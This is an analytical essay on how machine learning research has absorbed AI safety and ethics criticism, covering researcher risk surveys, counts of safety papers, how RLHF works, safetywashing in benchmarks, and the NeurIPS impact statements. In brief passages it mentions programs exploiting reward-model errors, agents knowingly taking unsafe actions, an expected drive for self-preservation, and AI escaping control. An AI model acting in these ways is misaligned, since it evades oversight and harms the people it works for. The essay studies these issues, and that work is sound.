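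Replying to critics of the surveys in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Grace accepts that researchers' forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable, but argues that they are still useful. Even rough guesses can disprove the often-repeated claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Governments also have to rely on some view of the future when they decide whether to regulate a technology. The criticism that the survey left out other risks is only partly fair, because the survey also asked about inequality, bias and authoritarian control.

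Wording clearly affects the forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines could do every occupation. The questions are nearly equivalent, yet the combined forecasts put a 50 percent chance at 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. In a separate 2023 study, college graduates put the risk of extinction from AI nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts doubts that this effect changed its own survey results much, because a researcher whose real guess was one in a million would be more likely to enter 0 or 1 percent than 5. That is a fair answer, but it does not show that respondents had thought hard about their estimates.

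Other surveys of AI researchers have found lower figures. In a 2019 survey, the median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent, but that survey had reworded many of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, 36 percent of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of the roughly 6,300 people in the target group took part.

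The larger problem is that people worried about AI may be more likely to reply. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates how much this can matter, since people who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave a median risk of about 50 percent before it began. To avoid attracting only such people, AI Impacts described its topic in the invitation as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk, and offered each participant $50. About 95 percent of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few left when they reached the questions about extinction. People who had given little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, which makes it unlikely that people already worried about the risk produced the result.

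The London survey is more exposed to this problem. It offered no payment, and about 4 percent of its 99,516 invitations produced usable replies (4,260). The paper's 7.6 percent response rate counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts objects that the team reported no effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias and apparently dropped 20 percent of completed surveys. The team says in the paper that it kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked a consent box, and acknowledges that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply.

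Neither survey team was neutral. Two funders concerned with catastrophic risks from AI paid for the AI Impacts survey, and Karanam describes the language of existential risk as having grown out of "a niche, Silicon Valley ideology". But both surveys contain findings that hold regardless of who did not respond. In 2023, more than 1,500 published AI researchers told AI Impacts that the chance of an extremely bad outcome was at least 5 percent. That is too many to call the worry a fringe belief, even if nobody else in the field agreed. The London survey collected hundreds of replies about misuse and misinformation, so it is wrong to describe researchers as preoccupied with extinction.

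### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Some researchers may be unconcerned about misaligned AI simply because they have never read the arguments about it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by surveying 111 people, about 10 percent of those invited. Most were academics, many of whom had published at NeurIPS. Roughly a tenth were safety researchers, mainly from a fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

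Field asked how well participants knew several ideas from the alignment literature. About 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's warning about the off switch, or had heard only the name. The figure was 58 percent for scalable oversight, one of the five topics in "Concrete Problems", and 33 percent for the alignment problem itself. These ideas had been in print for years, which suggests neglect, but more than 40 percent were just as unfamiliar with two established topics in machine learning. Researchers therefore often do not know terms from outside their specialty. Half the participants also agreed that advanced AI would develop a drive for self-preservation, so some accepted part of the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

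Researchers who knew the safety literature better tended to be slightly more worried. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with believing that people overstate catastrophic risks, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. The gap was larger on whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Of those who knew scalable oversight well, 15 percent agreed that they can, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

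The safety researchers probably account for part of that gap. About 26 people knew scalable oversight well, and about four of them agreed with the statement. If ten of the 26 were safety researchers who all disagreed, then about four of the other 16, or 25 percent, agreed. With so few people, chance could explain the remaining gap between 25 and 41 percent.

A correlation also cannot establish cause. People may worry less because they know little about alignment, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about it. Believing that human-level AI is near could also make people both more worried and more likely to read about alignment.

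Field ran a small experiment that could help separate these explanations. Each participant read one short text, chosen at random, and rated the same nine statements before and after. Three of the texts warned about technology, including one by Russell, and the fourth was a news article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the differences were not statistically significant. This counts against the idea that hearing the argument once is enough to change researchers' minds. It is weaker evidence about the effect of serious study, because the reading took under five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 per text.

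The much larger AI Impacts survey suggests that ignorance is not the main reason for low concern. On the questions about extinction, respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as respondents overall, while those who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9 percent. If unfamiliarity made people dismissive, those who had thought little about it should have been well below the overall median. The higher figure may again mean either that reading about the subject raised people's concern or that people who were already worried read more about it. LeCun knows the arguments well and remains unconvinced, as Hinton and Bengio did for years.

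Field concludes that some scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. This is possible, but the evidence is too weak to show how much scepticism it explains. A better test would randomly offer several hundred researchers a proper course on alignment and question them again a year later.

Among Field's participants, about 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements, since the shares add up to 120 percent. Quoting only one of these figures could therefore mislead readers by making the participants look either alarmed or dismissive.

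### Newer evidence

In March, AAAI (2025) published a report on the future of AI research, along with a poll of 475 people. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* notes that 67 percent of them were academics and 53 percent lived in North America. Of those polled, 76 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, and this belief gives them a reason to postpone worrying about AGI.

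In the same poll, 77 percent of members chose designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. This is weak evidence of caution, because few people would say that they prefer an unacceptable balance. It does not show how much risk members would accept, or whether they would delay a useful system to reduce that risk.

Later evidence comes from much smaller or hand-picked groups. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and academics were more sceptical than those at leading companies. Many expected these companies to keep their most capable models for internal use, where outsiders would find it harder to judge the danger.

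*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) examines the same risk. Its authors include Hinton, Bengio, researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Horvitz, who co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009. The list shows that senior figures now take the possibility seriously enough to study it, but people who agree to write such a paper, like people who sign a letter, are not a representative sample of the field.

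No large survey has yet measured AI researchers' views since the OpenAI break-ins of July 2026 and the calls for a slower pace that followed. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a November paper that posed the extinction question to 241 AI models, still used the 2023 survey for its human comparison.

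Opinion could have changed a lot since then. In 2023, researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, but it has already solved several. If they thought working on Russell's problem was no more valuable than working on others because powerful AI seemed decades away, they may now answer differently.

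## Which safety ideas does mainstream research take up, and in what form?

Publications show what researchers work on, beyond what they say about safety in surveys. Safety was almost absent from the leading machine learning conferences in 2019, and now about one in twelve accepted papers is about it. Those papers cover only some of the critics' proposals, and some ideas changed a good deal when the field adopted them.

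### Safety's share of publications

The most recent count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. A language model classified each paper as about safety or not based on its title and abstract. Safety here meant misalignment and the risks of the most advanced systems.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
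|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Most of the growth came after the release of ChatGPT, and from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of those organisations or their funders. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text (16 percent) did. This suggests that ordinary machine learning researchers have taken up the subject. But part of the rise may be relabelling. A paper on making chatbots follow instructions might have mentioned only usefulness in 2019, and would now probably mention alignment.

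The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, gave a lower estimate in *Still a drop in the bucket*. Using data through 2023, it found that safety made up about 2 percent of all AI research, even though annual safety output had grown 312 percent since 2018. ETO's *AI safety* page now covers 2019 to 2024 and lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, 21 percent of the total, which implies about 56,000 altogether. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports more than 130,000 articles on large language models over the same years.

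ETO's estimate is lower even though it defines safety more broadly. It compares safety papers with all English-language AI research instead of papers from three conferences, and it stops before the steepest growth. The two counts also include different papers, as some invented examples illustrate.

| Paper | Conference count | ETO |
|---|---|---|
| A method for finding hidden goals inside a model | Safety | Safety |
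| A test for racial bias in loan decisions | Fairness, a separate category | Safety |
| A list of open problems in alignment | Safety | Usually left out |
| An argument for a legal limit on training | Safety, if a conference accepts it | Usually left out |

ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* usually excludes research agendas and is less likely to include work on public policy. By these rules, ETO would probably leave out "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which gave the field much of its agenda. ETO's count therefore favours criticism that researchers have already turned into technical work.

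Researchers read AI safety work. ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article, although a few heavily cited papers can raise an average a lot.

### How training from human feedback works

The most widely used idea from safety research is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to repeat actions that earn a reward. Designers normally have to write the rule that assigns the reward, and a badly written rule produces the failures that Russell described.

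Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the written rule with human judgments. The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind and presented the method as a step towards solving misalignment, citing Bostrom and Russell. Paul Christiano went on to run OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to an interview by Filan (2021). The method has three steps, which run continuously:

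1. The program acts, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward from a second network, called the reward model.
2. A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. The reward model adjusts its scores to predict the person's choices.

If the reward model gives the two clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

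P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If the first clip scores 2 and the second scores 1, the predicted chance that the person picks the first is 73 percent. If the person picks the second, training raises its score relative to the first clip's.

Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. A good backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. They also found that people had to keep comparing examples of the program's behaviour during training, because otherwise it could exploit mistakes in the reward model. Other researchers had been training programs on human ratings since at least 2011. The team's main contribution was to reduce the human feedback needed enough to make the approach practical for deep learning, so people with no interest in safety might have developed it too.

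### Safety method or product feature?

After its initial training, a language model continues whatever text it is given, so a user who types a question may get a list of similar questions instead of an answer. OpenAI adapted RLHF to fix this. Its researchers first trained a model on answers that people had written, then had people rank the model's answers, and used those rankings to train a reward model. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

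ChatGPT, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), came out in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), which tracks the field through events and keyword searches, found 25 papers on RLHF on arXiv in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. It attributes the rise to RLHF becoming standard practice instead of a safety topic.

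Some people who worry about AI think the success of RLHF did harm. In the comments on Christiano's (2023) *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, one critic argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano defended the work in the post, arguing that imitating good answers works nearly as well and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway.

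The best comparison available to them was between two versions of GPT-3, an earlier one that OpenAI had trained to imitate highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF. A defender of the research called the difference real but modest, though the two versions may also have differed in other ways. The defender added that $10 billion was only 2 to 5 percent of AI investment that year and might bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks. The critic thought this money would speed up progress three to five times as much as other AI spending, or by 3 to 10 weeks. All these figures are guesses. The defender also doubted that RLHF depended on safety researchers, saying that John Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT and would have found something equally good. The critic replied that Schulman had safety motives too.

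Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was both a safety success and a gain in capability. It addresses part of the original safety problem by letting people train a system towards a goal they can recognise but not define. It also makes for a better product, because the system does what people want. The dispute is mainly about how much sooner that product arrived because of RLHF, which cannot be tested.

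RLHF leaves part of the problem unsolved. It relies on people being able to tell good behaviour from bad, and they may not be able to when a system writes code or proofs beyond their understanding. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* quotes Christiano describing it as a "basic solution" that would help researchers move on to harder alignment problems. The field adopted RLHF completely but has put less work into the problem it was supposed to lead to, which is supervising systems that people cannot easily check. At the three conferences, papers on alignment training outnumber papers on this problem, known as scalable oversight, by 457 to 164.

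### When capability counts as safety

If a bigger model automatically scores higher on a safety benchmark, a company can present ordinary scaling as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for this practice and measures how many benchmarks make it possible.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined them into one capability score for each model. The score is a weighted sum. The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of tests on which the models differ most. That single score captured 71 percent of the variation in the results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

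ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. As before, 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. Suppose there are five models, where rank 1 is the lowest.

| Model | Capability rank | Truthfulness score (rank) | Attacks resisted (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 31% (1) | 70% (4) |
| B | 2 | 44% (3) | 45% (2) |
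| C | 3 | 40% (2) | 80% (5) |
| D | 4 | 58% (4) | 40% (1) |
| E | 5 | 66% (5) | 60% (3) |

On truthfulness, only models B and C change places, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On attacks, Σd² = 26 and ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. A company that replaced model D with model E could advertise an eight-point gain in truthfulness even though it had only trained a bigger model.

The real benchmarks varied just as widely. In this table, a higher score on a benchmark always means a safer model.

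| What the benchmark is supposed to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of systems that people cannot easily check | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Fair decisions about loans, scholarships and the like | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resistance to prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
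| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the first four benchmarks tracked capability at least as closely as capability tests track each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks they studied had this problem. As an example of misuse, they cite Google DeepMind, which had reported one version of a bias test as a safety result although the test's creators had included that version only to check reading comprehension. That version had a 0.77 correlation with capability.

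The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, can make a model look better calibrated when it is only more accurate. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model's stated confidence is always 60 percent and it is right 60 percent of the time, while another's is always 90 percent and it is right 90 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the first model scores 0.24 while the second scores 0.09. Among language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure that isolates calibration.

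### Objections and later tests

A high correlation can be good news, because a model that becomes more truthful as it grows is safer in that respect. Ren and colleagues accept this and advise safety researchers to focus on problems that scaling will not fix. But the correlation alone cannot show whether the property improved or the benchmark failed to measure it.

Readers of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study, also objected that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so capability and safety could rise together without one causing the other. A researcher could also change the result by choosing different models. A co-author of the study agreed that the correlations might not hold for future models, but defended them as a starting point for deciding which problems will persist. With only 26 models, chance could easily produce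 a correlation of 0.3 in either direction, so the jailbreak result is compatible with no relationship.

NeurIPS published the study in 2024, so the field gave this criticism a hearing. Researchers have since found similar weaknesses in newer benchmarks. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email. One of these, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of agents' actions are safe or unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would beat five of the 21 models that gave usable answers. About 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, so the program would be right in 52.7 percent of its warnings and would miss no unsafe record. R-Judge's headline score combines those two figures as

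2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69.

Another of the benchmarks, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Its main score does not distinguish between refusing a task and failing at it, so a weak model can look safe because it is unable to complete the task. The small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score of 18 models, yet it recognised only 4 percent of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. Wang and colleagues also found that R-Judge's correlation with capability depends on the measure. The correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.71 for accuracy averaged over harmless and harmful records, but only 0.16 for the share of harmless records recognised.

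The wider collection of benchmarks has similar gaps. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 81 percent tested only for risks that researchers had defined in advance, and 79 percent relied mainly on pass or fail rates. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harm. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that, on several benchmarks, agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway, which a test of what a model knows about safety would not detect.

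According to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but reporting on responsible AI benchmarks remains sparse.

### What the conferences take up and what they leave out

Interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) make up 73 percent of the safety papers at the three conferences.

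| Subject | Safety papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Adversarial robustness and red-teaming | 584 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Safeguards | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 |
| Monitoring | 53 |
| Agent foundations | 27 |
| Policy and governance | 26 |
| Control, or limiting the harm a misaligned model could do | 9 |

Interpretability suits mainstream research well because researchers can study existing models with familiar tools and publish results without taking a position on superintelligence. Companies can also use the findings to fix faults in their products. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that the number of interpretability papers increased about nineteenfold between 2020 and 2025, and it lists several new companies that specialise in the subject.

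Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and decide, whatever its design. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was among the first to work on alignment, took up this approach in 2013, hoping to understand such agents before anyone built one. But developers train deep learning systems rather than designing their reasoning from explicit principles. Funders lost interest as experiments on real models became possible, and in 2024 MIRI moved from technical research to communications and policy.

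Ren and colleagues give a scientific reason for this decline. They call alignment theory "counterproductive" as a guide to machine learning research, because plausible arguments did not predict which benchmarks would track capability. Their evidence does not fully support this. They wrote down arguments for and against working on each subject and then calculated the correlations, but did not ask theorists for predictions in advance. They showed that plausible arguments can point both ways, which is a good reason to run experiments where possible but doesn't refute an argument about systems that nobody can yet test.

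Arguments for not building a system at all are even harder to find in this literature. Companies and governments, not conferences, decide what gets built, so the number of papers making such arguments is a poor measure of whether anyone has heeded them.

### Fit or merit?

The field may have adopted the safety ideas that fitted its methods, or it may have adopted the best ones. Both explanations predict the success of RLHF, which gave measurable results with standard tools, and the decline of agent foundations, which offered little that engineers could apply to neural networks. Ideas that had merit but did not fit the field's methods, or the reverse, are better evidence of which explanation is right.

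GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, was intended to help researchers study how people can get reliable answers from systems that know more than they do. The field enthusiastically adopted the questions, which anyone could score, but used them mostly to test how much models know and largely dropped this oversight problem. Wang and colleagues use GPQA as part of their capability measure, and Ren and colleagues found that it had a correlation of 0.78 with capability.

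Independent checking has clear scientific merit but brings researchers few rewards. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety claims need stronger evidence than performance claims because safety concerns rare and severe failures. A system that behaves safely 99.9 percent of the time would still fail 1,000 times in a million uses. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results and none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its main claim. Only one person judged the papers, and with such a small sample, the true share citing an independent check could be as high as 28 percent. Even so, safety researchers seem to have adopted the field's habit of rewarding new results more than checks of old ones.

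Expert opinion is a more direct measure of merit. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate 105 technical subjects by importance and by how much progress $10 million could buy in two years. Six of the ten most promising subjects concerned tests for dangerous capabilities, and monitoring AI agents also ranked near the top. Yet these two areas together account for less than 5 percent of the safety papers at the conferences, a low share that merit, as these specialists judge it, does not explain.

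Fit does not fully explain the pattern either, since dangerous-capability tests produce scores like any other benchmark. These subjects are newer, and the tests often need access to unreleased models or hazardous information, so much of the work may appear in reports by companies and government institutes instead. The ratings are also uncertain, because only three or four people rated some of the highest-ranked subjects. The two-year limit also puts theoretical work at a disadvantage. The specialists rated eight subjects as very important but too difficult for that period, including finding out what a model knows but does not report. Researchers may avoid such problems simply because they are hard.

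The field seems to choose which criticisms to test by how well they fit its existing methods, and merit matters more once testing begins. After researchers turned adversarial examples into a scored task, for instance, they gave a top prize to a paper that broke most of the published defences. Agent foundations never had a comparable test, so its decline does not show whether its ideas were wrong.

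## Have critics of present harms fared differently from critics of future loss of control?

Critics of present harms started with an advantage, because they could test systems that companies were already selling. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs through three commercial programs that guess a person's gender. The programs' error rates were at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men but as high as 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women. Others could check this gap, and a company could narrow it by training on more varied faces. If machine learning researchers take up the criticisms they can measure, they should have taken up this one.

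### A conference of their own

Buolamwini and Gebru presented their results at the first meeting of the conference now called FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). Tao and Varshney (2021), in *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society*, describe varied research under that name, including proposals for ethical principles, methods for measuring and reducing bias, and work that draws on feminist and decolonial theory. They note that many interpretability researchers do not think of their methods as having a social side, and that few of their papers appear at venues like FAccT.

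After some of this criticism, companies made decisions that cost them money. In June 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year. Both acted within weeks of the killing of George Floyd, so the protests over his death probably mattered at least as much as the research.

Critics could publish arguments about society as research results at FAccT. Birhane and colleagues published their study of the values in machine learning research there, and FAccT also published the paper over which Gebru had left Google. But because FAccT is a separate conference, other machine learning researchers can leave the subject to specialists. The critics' most ambitious attempt to reach those researchers was at NeurIPS.

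### The broader-impact experiment

In 2018 a group of computer scientists led by Brent Hecht proposed that peer reviewers expect authors to discuss the possible harms of their work as well as the benefits. NeurIPS adopted a version of this for 2020, requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, both positive and negative. However, the organisers told authors that no paper would be rejected solely because of its statement.

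Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, examined the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. About 10 percent of papers effectively opted out, some with only the words "Not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25 percent for theory papers and 2 percent for applied papers. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, accompanied OpenAI's GPT-3 paper and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. The paper won a best paper award the same year that OpenAI began selling access to the model.

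Ashurst and colleagues also counted positive and negative words and found an average of 4.6 positive and 3.6 negative words per statement. They call this a crude measure, but a closer reading supports it. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements and found that some mentioned no negative effects. One included the assurance that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research". Efficiency came up in 30 percent of the statements, bias in 24 percent and privacy in 19 percent. Loss of human control was not among the 11 types of impact the study identified. By 2020 many authors knew the terms for present harms, but few seem to have thought of loss of control when the conference asked what could go wrong.

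NeurIPS dropped the required section after one year and replaced it with a question on a checklist. In a blog post, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021), the organisers explained that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Answering "no" would not be grounds for rejection.

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion of social impact | Required, in its own section | Encouraged, anywhere in the paper |
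| Page limit | Statement did not count | Discussion counted, but the limit rose from 8 pages to 9 |
| Accepted papers with a discussion | 90% | 33% |
| Median length | 138 words | 113 words, in the main text |

The figures for 2021 come from Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*. They searched for phrases such as "societal impact", so they may have missed some discussions, though they found none when they read a dozen papers the search had passed over. Of the 231 statements they then read closely, only 26 proposed a way to reduce the harm, and five put one into practice. Others attributed possible harm to malicious users or biased data, which the researchers who wrote the statements considered outside their control.

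In 2021, NeurIPS reviewers could refer a paper to ethics specialists, and the organisers could reject it on ethical grounds in extreme cases. Outsiders cannot tell how often ethical concerns decided the outcome, because the reviews of 215 rejected papers referred to the specialists are not public.

The change to a checklist was selective absorption, since NeurIPS kept the question but made it easy to skip. The organisers had a reasonable case for the change, because a compulsory paragraph from a theorist is unlikely to protect anyone. Ashurst and colleagues add that one year with little guidance was too short a trial to judge.

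The checklist question about negative impacts is still in use. The version in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) includes an instruction for authors who answer "no" to explain why. In November 2026, *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical methods, included a completed checklist with the answer "No" and the explanation that it had mentioned benefits but not negative impacts. That answer may be fair for a statistical test, but someone building a surveillance tool could give it too.

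Critics of present harms had still gained recognition from the conference that critics of future loss of control had not. In 2021, the organisers' examples of negative impact included disinformation, surveillance, unfairness and the environmental harm of training large models, but not systems that escape human control.

### How separate are the two camps?

The two groups of critics also tend to work apart. In a December 2025 preprint, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They looked for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, using "ethics" to mean work on bias, accountability and similar harms. They then used a language model to remove papers that were not really about either subject. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both.

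The totals are nearly equal, so neither kind of criticism seems to have been shut out of publication. But three of the conferences, including FAccT, specialise in ethics or safety, so the balance at the general conferences may differ.

Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written a paper together and found that 83.1 percent of the links were between people in the same camp. For example, if four safety researchers and four ethics researchers had 12 links among them, that rate would mean about 10 links were within a camp.

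| Link between | Number of links |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 6 |
| Two ethics researchers | 4 |
| One of each | 2 |

Ten of the 12 links, or 83 percent, stay inside a camp. If the eight researchers had chosen partners at random, the expected share would be 43 percent, because 12 of the 28 possible pairs are in the same camp. Safety researchers have eight links, six of them with each other (75 percent), and ethics researchers have six, four of them with each other (67 percent). The real figures were 73.5 and 68.2 percent, so both camps were about equally inward-looking.

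Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 percent as collaboration between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. Yet the network includes only authors with at least two papers, and 51 percent of them had done work that touched on both. The three published percentages match each other exactly if every link joins people from just two camps. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side, and either choice would make the divide look sharper than it is.

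Part of the result is also automatic. Authors get their labels from their papers, so two people who have only published together will always be in the same camp. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with versions with randomly shuffled labels, but this does not correct for the problem. They also did not measure any other pair of subjects, such as vision and language, which might be just as separate.

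They also argue that a few people connect the two camps. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the camps. But the figure was 53 percent even with shuffled camp labels, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the whole network. It is more telling that 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other in five steps, compared with the 21.5 percent expected by chance. This suggests a real but modest separation.

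Counting keywords adds to the uncertainty, because authors may use different terms, such as "transparency" and "interpretability", for the same idea. Co-authorship also cannot show who reads or cites whom, and the study did not test how researchers outside both camps respond to either camp.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Relations between the two groups of critics have often been hostile. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces much of the public quarrel to the March 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause. The letter gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but researchers who study present harms objected that it dwelt on speculative risks and disregarded damage the industry was already doing. They argue that money, talent and attention are limited, so devoting them to preventing extinction delays help for people whom an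 algorithm denies a job or wrongly flags to the police.

Some critics add that talk of extinction benefits AI companies, because it implies that their products are very powerful and directs regulators towards future systems instead of present conduct. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which denied that their product was dangerous. AI companies admit the danger and argue that responsible people like themselves must therefore build the technology first.

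In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the distraction argument in experiments with 10,800 people. Reading headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the idea that public concern about one reduces concern about the other. It does not show whether legislators, who have to choose which bills to pass, behave the same way.

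The argument about money is harder to settle. Transformer, whose main funder is the foundation Coefficient Giving, reports that the foundation has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for very powerful AI. But this money was diverted from work on bias only if it would otherwise have gone there, and the donors chose the subject because they feared catastrophe. The two fields do compete for talented students, because each student can write only one thesis.

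The charge of corporate convenience has force against executives who warn of extinction and keep building, but little against people who want superintelligence banned, since a ban would block the same companies' main ambition. Commercial pressure can also work on critics of present harms. In a 2024 special issue of the journal *First Monday*, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the editors wrote that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what mainstream computer science can publish. In Ashurst and colleagues' data, 39 percent of NeurIPS papers in 2020 had an author from industry, which shows the potential for such influence. But FAccT, also a computer science conference, has published severe criticism of those companies.

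Bristow and colleagues report that people worried about loss of control, for their part, feel mocked instead of answered, and that some of them compare work on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. Much of the quarrel depends on how likely AI is to escape control, since that determines whether spending money on prevention is wasteful or neglecting the risk is reckless. The two sides also weigh harms differently. People worried about loss of control tend to count everyone who might be affected, including future generations, while critics of present harms tend to give priority to people who are already disadvantaged.

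Bristow and colleagues consider the division into two camps a caricature, because many people hold views from both. Both camps tend to think that companies do not take their responsibilities seriously, and they support many of the same regulations.

### Is structural criticism too vague to use?

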